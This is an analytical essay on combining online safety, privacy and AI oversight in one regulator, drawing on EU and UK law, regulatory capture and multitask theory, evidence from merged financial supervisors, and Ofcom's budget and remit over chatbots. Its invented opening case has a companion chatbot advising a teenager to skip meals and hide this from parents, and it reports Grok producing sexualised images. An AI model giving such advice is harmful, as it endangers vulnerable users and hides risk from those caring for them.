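# Combining online safety, privacy and AI oversight in a single regulator

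## What the three mandates are and how regulators can be arranged

Countries began regulating privacy, online safety and artificial intelligence at different times, and many gave them to different agencies. Data protection statutes go back to the 1970s, when European legislators worried about government and company databases. Laws that hold social media firms responsible for harm to their users date mostly from the past decade, and laws on AI itself are newer still. Each law gives a public body a mandate, meaning a set of powers and duties over one kind of problem. A single product can now raise all three problems, so governments have to decide whether one body or several should deal with it. A combined regulator is one agency that holds two or more of the three mandates. Canada's Parliament is now considering a 2026 proposal for a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission.

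Consider an invented case. A 14-year-old confides in a companion chatbot, an app in which an AI system plays the part of a friend, partner or therapist. The app stores the conversations. After some weeks the teenager writes about feeling worthless, and the chatbot's advice is to skip meals and keep it from their parents. The first half of this story, at least, is ordinary. Ofcom, in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), put adult use lower, at two thirds, and found that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. (Ofcom is Britain's communications regulator, and also its online safety regulator.)

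### What each mandate covers

The online safety mandate is the power to make platforms and similar services assess and reduce harm to their users. The regulator mostly checks whether a company looked for risks and acted on them, and seldom rules on a single post. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, works this way and demands extra care for children. The EU's counterpart is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. As Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them, and Articles 34 and 35 also require the very largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission polices those largest services, and national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators handle the rest.

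Both laws may miss the harmful advice in the teenager's case, even though it looks like the plainest online safety matter there, because they grew out of concern about people posting things for others to see. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) gives three conditions that together put a chatbot outside the British Act: users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A simple text companion meets all three. The Act does apply if the same chatbot is inside a social network.

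In December 2026 the British ministry responsible opened a consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Act, using a power that Parliament had granted earlier in the year. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) notes that this harm is hard to police partly because a chatbot talks to one person in private, often for hours, so parents and regulators see little of it. But the consultation concerns illegal content, such as material that encourages suicide, so advice to skip meals may still not be covered. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would go further for minors by putting safety-by-design duties directly on companion and general chatbots.

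The privacy mandate is the power to enforce rules on how organisations collect, use and share personal data. In the EU those rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. An organisation needs a lawful ground for using someone's data, must collect no more than it needs and must explain how it uses the data. Individuals can demand to see their data and to have it corrected or deleted. A data protection authority, the public body that enforces privacy law, can order changes and impose fines. In the example, every stored conversation is personal data, and whatever the teenager wrote about their health gets stronger protection. Whether the teenager can consent to online data use without a parent depends on the country, because Article 8 of the GDPR lets each one set the minimum age between 13 and 16.

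Italy's data protection authority has already used this mandate against Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka that lets users create a virtual confidant, therapist or romantic partner. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarised the case in *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. The Italian authority blocked the app in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that until the block Luka had not identified a legal basis for its data use and had no age checks, although the company had said that minors were not among its users. None of the infringements concerned the quality of what Replika told people.

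AI oversight is the supervision of AI models and systems, under whatever law gives a regulator that power. The model is the trained network that produces the text, and the system is the product built around it, including the interface, instructions and memory. The *EU AI Act* (2024) covers both. It bans a few practices outright, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act does not change the GDPR, so companies must comply with both.

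Article 5 of the Act could protect the teenager, because it bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age. But the authority would have to show that the exploitation materially distorted the child's behaviour, or aimed to, in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A single bad answer probably would not meet this test. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not have relationships with chatbots in mind when they designed the Act, and that the trouble often builds up over weeks of messages that look harmless one by one. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours strict AI rules, reached a similar conclusion about EU law as a whole in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026).

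### Where the mandates overlap, and what none of them reaches

A service needs to know which users are children in order to protect them. Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age, from a typed-in birthday to an identity document or a face scan. It is the clearest case of two mandates meeting in one feature, since online safety law pushes companies to check thoroughly and privacy law pushes them to collect little data. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation in January into Novi, which runs a character companion chatbot, over whether it had the "highly effective" age checks that the Online Safety Act requires of services with pornographic material. The Italian authority had earlier treated missing age checks on Replika, another companion chatbot, as a data protection failure.

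The two demands can be partly reconciled. The EDPB's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) accepts age checks as a child safety measure, but requires them to be effective and the least intrusive available. Checking the age of every visitor to a harmless service would fail that standard. Where a check is justified, the service may need only a yes or no. A third party can verify the user's age and issue a token, so the service never sees the user's document. The company may not use the check to identify, locate, profile or track anyone. Where the risk to users is high, it must carry out a written data protection impact assessment before it starts. Good engineering therefore removes much of the conflict, but every method makes mistakes, and somebody still has to decide how much intrusion a lower error rate is worth.

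Memory is a harder case. The KIDS Act proposal would stop companions and chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, partly because a long record contains more sensitive information and partly because it can feed an unhealthy attachment. But if a teenager mentions suicide one night, a chatbot with no record of the conversation could miss the warning the next day, as Roeingh observes, so the proposal allows reuse where safety requires it. Privacy and safety both bear on how wide that exception should be, and officials trained in one field will be inclined to set it differently from officials trained in the other.

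The teenager's parents might also reasonably want to know whether the developer of the underlying model trained it to prefer answers that keep people talking, whether anyone saw this kind of advice in testing before release, and whether other apps that use the same model have the same fault. Online safety law, where it applies, covers the service's own risk assessment. Privacy law covers training only to the extent that it used personal data, and even there the Italian authority left the lawfulness of data use across the life of Replika's underlying system to a separate proceeding.

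The AI Act comes closest, but it has two large limits. It ties "systemic risk" to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a companion app can run on a smaller one. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The KIDS Act might not close this gap. Roeingh notes that agreeable, human-like behaviour can come from training, and that Article 14, the proposal's main provision on chatbots, does not expressly cover training. A small company that adapts a mid-sized open model into a companion chatbot may never have to explain to any regulator how it did so.

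### Four ways to arrange the regulators

A combined regulator would take the parents' complaint once. The same investigators could ask for the conversation logs, the age checks and the risk assessment, and the same board would decide how long the app may keep its records. Brazil and Singapore have combined regulators. The European Commission is also one by this definition, since it holds online safety powers over the largest platforms and AI powers over general-purpose models, though national authorities keep most privacy enforcement. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, brought the Commission's two mandates closer together by giving it supervisory powers under the AI Act over AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. Combined regulators can differ greatly, from two divisions that share a building and a chair to one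 team with one budget. A merger also changes who applies the law without changing what the law covers, so if the online safety statute doesn't cover a standalone chatbot, a combined regulator's online safety division can't regulate it under that statute either.

Other governments keep separate regulators and add a regulators' forum, a standing arrangement in which they share information and coordinate without merging. Britain has the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members are Ofcom and the privacy, competition and financial regulators. Ofcom's *Safety technology* page lists a May 2024 statement, updated in March 2026, on how Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, intend to collaborate over online services. At EU level, the EDPB works with the Commission on age verification under the DSA, according to Mondaq's *EDPB adopts statement on age assurance*,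 and in 2025 it widened a task force on ChatGPT to cover AI enforcement generally. Forums are cheap and quick to set up, but their members usually cannot outvote or overrule one another, so the parents may still need to complain twice and the company may still get two sets of instructions.

Governments can also leave AI to sector regulators, which each oversee one industry, such as finance or medicines, including the AI used there. A financial supervisor already knows how to recognise a bad lending decision, whether or not software made it. But this approach leaves gaps. The companion chatbot may fall under the medicines regulator if the company markets it as a treatment for depression, but it belongs to no sector if the company markets it as a friend.

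A lead regulator coordinates the others and may take the decision in shared cases, while they keep their own powers. European privacy law does this across borders. The authority in the country where a firm has its main EU base leads, and the other national authorities can object. The AI Act divides the work in a related way, and in the teenager's case the division depends on who makes the general-purpose model underneath the companion. Under the July amendments, if one company (or group) makes both, the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervision unit, supervises both alone, with exceptions for areas such as those that already have a sector regulator. If a start-up licenses the model from someone else, a national authority generally supervises the app and the Commission supervises the model. In either case, the data protection authority supervises how the conversations are handled. Galissaire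 reports that the KIDS Act would bring companions under this same structure instead of creating a new body, which would make coordination more important.

### Four tests for comparing them

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, or another interest, instead of the public. Useful evidence includes who funds the agency, where its senior staff come from and go next, whether draft rules soften after private meetings, and whether it acts against the biggest companies. A low number of fines proves little, because capture, a small budget and good compliance could each explain it equally well. A regulator that oversees several industries might be harder for any one of them to dominate, and formal models of capture examine when this is true. This protection looks weaker here than in most fields because Google and Meta run platforms, hold vast amounts of personal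 data and build AI models, so they would lobby the regulator on all three mandates.

Mission conflict occurs when pursuing one of an agency's tasks weakens another. The chatbot's memory is an example. Evidence against combining regulators includes a fall in staff, budget or number of cases for an agency's first mandate after it gains a second, or a safety rule that overrides a privacy objection without published reasons. Evidence in favour includes consistent guidance and decisions that openly explain the trade-off. The conflict remains when regulators are separate, but it becomes public when companies receive contradictory demands and complain about them. The absence of public disputes at a combined agency is therefore poor evidence either way, because the staff may have settled the disagreement well or a manager may have suppressed it.

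Expertise is easier to check. The teenager's case calls for a privacy lawyer, someone who understands adolescent mental health, and an engineer who can test a model, and the engineers are scarce and expensive. An agency's expertise can be judged by how many such people it employs, whether it can obtain and test a model, and whether its technical findings survive in court. Italy's authority did technical assessments of Replika's newer age checks and found them deficient, which is decent evidence that a privacy regulator can examine a narrow feature but much weaker evidence that the same staff could assess a large model. EU legislators evidently saw staffing as a problem in July 2026, when they used the amending law to call for enough permanent, technically expert staff at the AI Office. A combined regulator could pool its few engineers across mandates, but it could also spread them too thin.

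Democratic accountability covers the means by which elected bodies, courts and the public can question, correct or replace a regulator. It is in some tension with independence, which is freedom from ministers' direction over individual decisions, secured by rules on appointment, dismissal and budget. Published reasons, regular questioning by a parliament and a working right of appeal count in an arrangement's favour. It counts against an arrangement if a minister can sack the chair over one case, or if several agencies can each blame another when something goes wrong. An agency also fails on accountability if it stretches its powers past what legislators granted, even with good motives. Ofcom declined to do this over chatbots in December 2025, when it said that it could act only on harms the Online Safety Act covers and that any wider power was a matter for government and Parliament. A year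 later the government was still consulting on how to extend the Act.

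## What research on multi-purpose regulators predicts

Governments have long merged and split regulators, mostly in finance, energy and telecommunications. Economists and lawyers have produced a fair amount of theory about when this works, but less evidence. Hardly any of this research deals with online safety, privacy and AI together, so it can only suggest what to look for.

### Does splitting regulators prevent capture?

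Suppose a chatbot company has two secrets. It trained its model on personal data it had no right to use, and the model failed the company's own safety tests. If neither secret comes out, the company keeps profits worth 100. If one comes out it keeps 30, and if both do it keeps nothing. A single regulator that has discovered both could demand favours worth up to 100 for its silence, either in cash or as the promise of a well-paid job later. To keep that regulator honest, the government has to make honesty worth at least 100 to it, through pay, prestige or the threat of punishment.

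If each secret is instead held by a different regulator, and neither knows what the other has found, the regulators can demand less. Silence about the data is worth 70 to the company if the safety failure stays hidden, but only 30 if the other regulator exposes it, so a regulator that wants to be sure of a deal can ask for no more than 30. The same limit applies to the other regulator, so the government now has to pay a total of 60, instead of 100, to keep them honest.

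The numbers are invented, but the reasoning simplifies a formal model from Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), which showed that dividing information among regulators who might serve themselves weakens each one's bargaining position. The result holds for offers that a firm would accept whatever its circumstances, but a regulator willing to risk refusal could ask for 70 and sometimes get it. In the example, the secrets must also affect each other's value. If each were worth 50 regardless of the other, two regulators could still extract 100 between them.

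Keeping regulators ignorant of each other's findings is an unreliable protection, because a regulators' forum exists to share them. Two agencies that pool their files know as much as one merged agency would. But each would also notice if the other failed to act on its evidence, which is probably the more useful protection in practice.

Splitting oversight between regulators also has a drawback. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modelled two regulators who act one after the other on the same firm. Compared with a single regulator, they left the firm with less profit from its private knowledge but made the outcome less efficient. A chatbot company facing two sets of demands could likewise end up with a worse product than either regulator wanted.

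In both models the firm has to face both regulators, but the outcome differs when it can choose between them. Rachel Barkow, an American law professor, described such a case in *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010). Two federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision, were funded by fees from the banks and savings institutions they supervised, and an institution could switch from one to the other with little effect on its business. To attract fee payers, both agencies used their powers to override state consumer protection laws. European privacy law has a milder version of this weakness, because a company has some say over where it puts its main EU base, and so over which national authority leads its supervision.

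The best-known argument on the other side comes from a 1992 article on agency design by Jonathan Macey, another American law professor. He argued that an agency overseeing one industry hears mostly from that industry, while an agency overseeing several industries with opposed interests hears from all sides, so no industry can count on winning. Macey thought legislators understood this, and that giving an industry its own agency was one way to do it a lasting favour. Some history fits his argument. Bagley, in testimony to the US Senate in 2010, recalled that Congress passed a series of health and safety statutes around 1970 that applied across the whole economy. After that, it was much harder to argue that industries were obtaining regulation for their own benefit, although companies remained far better organised than the public.

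Barkow worried about the same one-sided pressure, but concentrated on money, hiring and outside checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets, did nothing about widespread trading abuses until New York's attorney general brought a case under state law. Specialists blamed the movement of staff between the commission and private law firms. The episode supports overlapping powers, because a second enforcer with a different career path acted when the main one would not.

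Macey's argument is much weaker when the same firms operate in every market. If three agencies each oversee ten different companies of equal size, merging the agencies cuts each company's share of the lobbying from a tenth to a thirtieth. If the same ten companies operate in all three markets, each still has a tenth after the merger and needs to win over one agency instead of three. The big technology firms are much closer to the second case.

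A privacy authority that takes on online safety would still deal with a wide range of organisations, because privacy law also covers hospitals, shops, banks and employers. Technology firms also disagree with each other. Meta, for example, has wanted app stores to check users' ages, while Apple has resisted doing so. On such a question a merged regulator would hear opposed interests, as Macey's argument requires. But if every large AI developer wants the same answer, say on whether outsiders may test models before release, the regulator would hear the same view from all of them. So the argument that merging protects against capture applies only to some decisions, and probably not to the ones that matter most to AI oversight.

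### Why agencies neglect slow work

The theory of mission conflict starts from a problem about pay, and Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of it in 1991. An employer gives a worker two tasks but can measure the results of only one. A bonus for the measured task draws the worker's time away from the other. The best bonus is therefore smaller than it would be if the measured task were the only one, and is sometimes zero.

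Suppose a combined regulator has 100 staff. Each complaint handler closes 100 complaints a year, and an audit of an AI model takes five people a full year. With the staff split evenly, the agency closes 5,000 complaints and finishes 10 audits a year. Ministers and newspapers follow the complaint numbers, but hardly anyone reads the audits. Managers who are neither lazy nor corrupt therefore move 40 people from audits to complaints. The agency now closes 9,000 complaints, an 80% improvement in its published figures, but finishes only two audits. The loss of the other eight has no visible effect until a model does harm, and even then nobody can prove that an audit would have caught the fault.

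Holmström and Milgrom suggested that an employer could weaken the reward for the measured task, or put the measurable work in one job and the rest in another. The regulator could therefore pay less attention to complaint counts, or prevent managers from reassigning auditors. A separate agency would protect the auditors most, but it would have to defend its own budget every year, with ten audits to show for its 50 staff. The legislature may then shift money away from audits, as the managers would have done.

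Few officials get bonuses, so in a 1999 paper on the missions of government agencies, Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole assumed that officials work for their reputations. In a simplified version of their model, the result of each task is the sum of the agency head's talent, the effort put into that task, and luck. Observers estimate the head's talent from the results. If talent has variance $T$ and luck has variance $L$, each of $n$ results gets a weight of $T/(nT+L)$ in that estimate. When the two variances are equal, the weight is 1/2 with one task, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three.

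In this model, an extra hour on any task does half as much for the reputation of a head with three mandates as for a head with one, and the head with three works less in total. This is because several results together reveal talent more fully, so effort has less influence on reputation. The effect depends on the same talent serving every task. If running a complaints service and judging a neural network take unrelated talents, the weight on each result stays at 1/2 however many tasks there are. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about merging similar mandates than dissimilar ones.

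In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the environmental law scholar Eric Biber applied this reasoning to real agencies. He argued that an agency with several goals will tend to underperform on those that are hard to measure and interfere with its main one. For example, American land agencies sold timber but also had to protect wildlife. Creating a separate wildlife agency does not remove this trade-off, since somebody still has to decide how many trees to cut, but the second agency can be given a say in the decision. American law does this by requiring federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that may harm endangered species. Similarly, a privacy authority could have the right to comment publicly before an online safety regulator requires age checks.

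### How combined agencies have performed in the United States

The largest test of these ideas is Christopher Carrigan's doctoral thesis, *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), which he developed into a book (Carrigan, 2017). He compared 144 US federal agencies using the White House budget office's ratings of almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He used the part of the rating that covered results, scored from 0 to 100. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work, such as collecting revenue or distributing funds, averaged 47.9, while the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was still about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for budgets and for either political leaning or the parent department.

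A review of the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the combined agencies scored 32% below agencies that only regulate. By the thesis's averages, the agencies that only regulate scored 32% higher, so the combined ones scored 24% lower. Neither percentage deserves much weight, because there were just 11 agencies that only regulated.

Carrigan found that regulatory and other programmes within combined agencies scored about the same, averaging 49.0 and 48.2. If managers were simply moving staff towards visible work, one side should have done well while the other suffered. Combining the two kinds of programme seems to have lowered both scores, which is closer to what the reputation model predicts. In one of Carrigan's regressions, the predicted score was lowest where regulation took about two fifths of an agency's budget, so an even mix may be worse than one dominant mission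 with a small second one, though this estimate is rough.

Carrigan's finding has two limitations. The ratings came from the Bush administration, and fairly conservative agencies scored about 11 points higher than fairly liberal ones, a larger difference than the effect of combining missions. Carrigan adjusted for this, though perhaps not perfectly. The more serious limitation here is that Carrigan defined multi-purpose agencies as those that regulated and also did something else, so an agency that only enforced privacy and online safety law would not count. The finding bears more directly on a regulator that also has to promote its industry, as Singapore's does.

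Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the people or firms their programmes dealt with. A regulator that handles age assurance under both online safety and privacy law is in a similar position.

Carrigan's main case study, the Minerals Management Service, complicates the lesson. The service leased the American seabed for oil and gas, collected the royalties and policed the safety of the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the Interior Department split it into three, arguing that its missions conflicted. But the department had created the service in 1982 because the previous agencies had failed to coordinate the same tasks. The royalty staff and the offshore staff worked largely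 apart, so Carrigan doubts that collecting royalties distracted anyone from safety. Leasing and safety were closely linked, but the push for more drilling came mainly from politicians and public opinion, and a different structure might not have changed that. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to make the general point that combining competing missions can work better than separating them when the underlying tasks need coordination.

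### What happened in finance

From the 1980s onwards, many countries merged their supervisors of banks, insurers and securities firms, and by the end of 2004 there were 29 fully merged supervisors. In *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (2006), International Monetary Fund economists Čihák and Podpiera used assessments of how well countries met international standards for supervision. Their banking sample had 65 countries, 12 of them with a merged supervisor. On an index from 30 to 120, the merged supervisors scored about 14 points higher. They were also mostly in richer countries, and after adjusting for income the lead shrank to about 5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

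The results for insurance and securities were a little better. In a smaller sample of 36 countries, merged supervisors still scored higher on four of the eight measures after adjustment for income, by 0.34 to 0.42 points on a four-point scale, but only one of those differences was significant at the 5% level. The quality of supervision also varied less between sectors under merged supervisors. There were no apparent savings, since the number of supervisory staff in the 14 countries that merged between 1998 and 2002 grew by 16% from 1996 to 2003, against 23% across all 61 countries with data, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

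Čihák and Podpiera say none of this shows causation, since countries with good supervisors may be more inclined to merge them. They also warn about the merger process. A review of Australia's merger found that experienced staff left, industry knowledge took time to rebuild, and supervision got worse for a while.

The study is also limited because it counted a country as integrated if one agency checked the solvency of banks, insurers and securities firms, whether or not that agency also protected consumers. It therefore looked at one task spread over several industries, while a regulator combining online safety, privacy and AI oversight would have several tasks, often applied to the same companies.

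Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which replaced ten bodies, combined both industries and tasks. It supervised the solvency of financial firms as well as how they treated customers. These tasks resemble the audits and complaints of the 100-person agency, because customers who buy a bad pension complain, while a badly funded bank can look healthy until the week it fails. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, suffered a run in September 2007, and the government had to rescue much larger banks a year later. In a 2009 review of the crisis, the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, accepted with hindsight that it had focused too much on the treatment of customers and too little on solvency. Parliament then split the FSA. Since April 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has supervised the solvency of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, and the Financial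 Conduct Authority has regulated conduct.

This is the closest real case to the multitask model, but it is only one case, and an ambiguous one. American supervision was split among many agencies, and it failed as well. Carrigan recounts that neither the New York Federal Reserve nor the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped the investment bank Lehman Brothers from using accounting devices to hide its debts. The British split also doesn't contradict the IMF economists. One agency still supervises the solvency of banks, insurers and big securities firms, so Britain would probably still count as integrated under their definition. Britain gave up the combination of tasks, so its experience is more relevant here than the 65-country comparison.

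### What it cost to create Ofcom

Ofcom replaced five regulators of broadcasting, radio, telecommunications and spectrum in December 2003, three years after the government announced the merger. The government had estimated only the preparatory costs, at £5 million. *The creation of Ofcom* (2006), a National Audit Office report, put the identifiable cost at £79.3 million. Of this, £56.8 million was a government loan that licence holders had to repay through their fees, and most of the rest went on offices that Ofcom no longer needed. The real figure may be much higher, because nobody recorded the staff time that the merger took away from regulating.

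Ofcom, the merged agency, spent £122 million in 2004-05, while the auditors estimated that its five predecessors would have spent £139 million. At that saving of £17 million a year, the merger would pay for itself in a little under five years. The comparison is generous to Ofcom because the £139 million includes an £8 million allowance for VAT, which Ofcom had to pay but three of the predecessors could reclaim. Two of the predecessors already paid some VAT, and the auditors could not find out how much to deduct for this.

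Staff numbers fell from 1,152 to 822, but the wage bill fell by only about 8% because Ofcom chose to employ fewer, better-paid people. It deliberately recruited from industry and consultancy, which was good for expertise but is also a warning sign of regulatory capture.

The National Audit Office also interviewed companies that Ofcom regulated, and they thought that regulation had become much better coordinated and that Ofcom was more capable than its predecessors. Many said that Ofcom could not have opened BT's local telephone lines to competitors under the old arrangement. But their views were mixed on whether they now had fewer contacts to deal with, lower costs or lighter burdens, which the government had promised them.

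Parts of the merger that created Ofcom went badly for ordinary reasons. Ministers appointed the chairman only in July 2002, and a chief executive followed six months later. Consultants had already produced detailed plans at a cost of about £4.5 million, and the new chief executive reopened much of that work. On its first day Ofcom was still running 45 of its predecessors' 70 computer systems.

The most important gap for accountability was that no one had collected data on how well the five regulators Ofcom replaced had performed, so Parliament could not tell whether regulation had improved. When the National Audit Office returned in 2010, it found that Ofcom cost 27% less than its predecessors but still could not assess whether it was meeting its objectives (The Register, *Ofcom fails comms test*, 2010). The auditors made a similar complaint about the FSA in the years before it was split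 up, telling it to do more to demonstrate its impact and to find out what its various activities cost.

### Which functions belong together

David Hyman and William Kovacic, a former chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in 2014 that legislators deciding where to place a new function should ask how well it fits an agency's existing functions, whether the agency has the capacity for it, and how it will affect the agency's standing. By these criteria, age assurance is a good candidate for a combined regulator, because the same engineers can assess how accurate a check is and what data it collects. Testing a general-purpose AI model for dangerous capabilities has much less in common with either online safety or privacy work.

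Political standing may be the harder problem. Online safety regulators get drawn into fights about free speech that privacy authorities mostly avoid. A merged agency could lose political support over one order to remove a video, then have its privacy budget cut the next year. Independence helps protect against this. In a survey of regulatory design, Carrigan and Poole (2015) credit independence with more durable decisions and deeper expertise, but list weaker accountability and possible capture among its drawbacks.

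### How far the results transfer, and what to look for

The models of capture come from utility regulation, where a regulator sets prices for a monopoly whose true costs it cannot see. Online regulators do not set prices, but they also oversee companies that know far more than they do, for instance about internal research and failed tests. The reasoning about concealment should therefore carry over, though the size of the effect is unknown.

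The findings on the quality of financial supervision transfer less well. Financial supervisors license firms, receive regular figures from them and can close them down, and the IMF economists could measure their work against agreed international standards. AI oversight has no comparable standards yet. The warnings about transition probably transfer best, because pensions, leases and incompatible computer systems cause much the same problems everywhere. Ofcom took three years from announcement to opening, which would be a very long time in AI.

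With those reservations, the research gives several predictions to check against actual regulators:

- When an agency gains a new mandate, its staff and published output should drift towards whatever is easiest to count. Ofcom and CNIL, France's data protection authority, both took on new work on top of an established job, so their staffing and casework are the place to look. If model testing grows as fast as complaint handling, the multitask model is a poor guide.
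- A combined regulator should stand up to large technology firms better than a single-purpose one when those firms disagree with each other, and no better when they agree. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which has only an online safety mandate, provides a comparison.
- Promoting an industry should do more damage to an agency's regulation than holding a second regulatory mandate does. Singapore is the test.
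- Combining should help most on problems where the same facts matter to both mandates, such as age checks. It should do little for questions about how a developer trained its model.
- Any merger should cost more than its sponsors expect and slow down enforcement at first. Canada could at least avoid Ofcom's other mistake by measuring how its existing privacy regulator performs before the change.
- Where several regulators can act on the same product, some should move when others hesitate, at the price of duplicated demands on the company. Few products have come before as many regulators at once as Grok did.

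## Ofcom: online safety inside a communications regulator

Ofcom holds only one of the three mandates, online safety, and carries it out alongside older duties that have little to do with AI. It regulates phone and broadband networks, television and radio, video on demand, post, and the radio spectrum that wireless devices use. It recently absorbed the small regulator of premium-rate phone lines, and it is preparing to oversee the security of data centres under a bill that was before Parliament in mid-2026. It does not enforce privacy law, apart from a rule against unwarranted invasions of privacy in television and radio programmes, and it has no general power to supervise AI models. Ofcom therefore shows what happens when an established agency with many duties takes on online safety, but it is not a combined regulator of the kind Canada proposes.

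### Budget, staff and fees

Ofcom (2026), in its annual report for 2025/26, gives the following budgets.

| Year | Core duties (£ million) | Online safety (£ million) | Total, including smaller items (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 139.1 | 41.6 | 180.7 |
| 2023/24 | 140.0 | 47.0 | 187.6 |
| 2024/25 | 140.5 | 66.0 | 213.5 |
| 2025/26 | 143.8 | 72.6 | 227.6 |

Online safety's budget rose by about 75% in three years, while the budget for core duties rose by about 3%. The accounts also break down all of Ofcom's spending by sector, and there the cost of online safety is higher, at £88.8 million or 39% of the total. The difference is probably a share of overheads such as offices and IT. On that measure, online safety is now Ofcom's most expensive area of work, ahead of spectrum management at £56.9 million.

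Ofcom had 1,676 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of March 2026, 68 more than a year earlier, and attributed the increase mainly to online safety. If online safety staff cost about as much as their colleagues, the two spending figures imply between 530 and 650 people. SCL, a British technology law society, reports in *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026) that the Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, so Ofcom can investigate only a tiny fraction of them.

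Platforms paid nothing towards this work at first. Taxpayers in effect funded it, because Ofcom kept part of its spectrum licence fees, which would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. From 2026/27 large companies pay instead. A company owes a fee if its regulated services earn at least £250 million a year worldwide, including at least £10 million from British users. In her letter *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), technology secretary Liz Kendall set the £250 million threshold on Ofcom's recommendation.

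According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees*, the regulator divides its online safety costs by the combined qualifying revenue of all the companies that have to pay, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own qualifying revenue. The total can't exceed Ofcom's costs, and any surplus or shortfall carries over to the next year. *Paying the price of online safety*, a guide by the law firm Katten, gives an expected rate of 0.02% to 0.03%. At that rate, a company with £100 billion of qualifying revenue would pay £20 million to £30 million, or roughly a fifth to a third of what online safety cost Ofcom last year.

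A few very large companies will therefore probably fund much of their own supervision. Barkow's American banking example shows how that can go wrong, but platforms can't take their fees to a friendlier regulator as those banks did. They also can't reduce Ofcom's budget by lobbying it, because the government caps Ofcom's spending and the formula only divides the cost among companies. They have a better chance of gaining influence through the ministers who set the cap and the threshold.

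### How the Online Safety Act reaches AI

The Act has no category for AI services, so it covers a chatbot only if it involves sharing, search or pornography. Even then, it may cover only some of what the chatbot does, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. For example, if someone asks a chatbot about a news story and it searches the web, the duties on illegal content apply to its answer. If the person then asks for a picture and the chatbot makes one without searching, those duties generally don't apply to the picture unless other users can share it.

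| What the chatbot does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its output with other users | Illegal content and child safety duties apply to the shared content |
| Searches several websites or databases | The same duties apply to search results |
| Generates pornography | The provider must have highly effective age checks |
| None of these | No duties; ministers plan to add illegal content duties |

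This is why Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers the power behind December's consultation, but that power has no effect until they use it. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government is asking how to close the gap, not whether to. It proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom. DCMS says the category might include image, video and audio generators, along with tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess and reduce the likelihood that their service produces illegal content. Ofcom could fine those that did not up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The consultation closes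 on 26 January 2027 and ministers intend to lay the regulations later that year, so for now standalone chatbots remain outside the Online Safety Act.

Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, including with AI. That law is aimed at the person who makes or requests the image, and it did not bring standalone chatbots under Ofcom's remit.

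The planned regulations would take Ofcom some way into AI oversight, because a provider would have to examine what its system can produce before anyone posts it. A start-up that licenses a model from a larger company would have to answer for the output of a model it did not train, so Ofcom would need people who can judge whether a filter around the model is enough or whether the developer has to change the model itself. Ofcom has an online safety technology team that has studied AI search services and defences against deepfakes, but it also lists competition for data and AI specialists among its main risks. If it struggles to hire them for its existing work, model testing will be even harder to staff.

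### Did online safety crowd out the older work?

The squeeze on Ofcom's core budget began long before it took on online safety, as its fees for core duties have been roughly flat in cash for a decade. The core budget rose by 3% over three years in which prices rose much faster, so it shrank in real terms. Ofcom describes the squeeze as efficiency.

Unlike the imaginary agency in the previous section, Ofcom keeps each industry's fees separate. Broadband companies' fees pay for telecoms regulation, broadcasters' fees for broadcasting regulation and Royal Mail's for postal regulation, and Ofcom returns any surplus to the companies that paid it. Managers can't simply spend telecoms fees on investigating pornography sites. They can still shift their own attention and their best staff between areas, and the accounts wouldn't show it.

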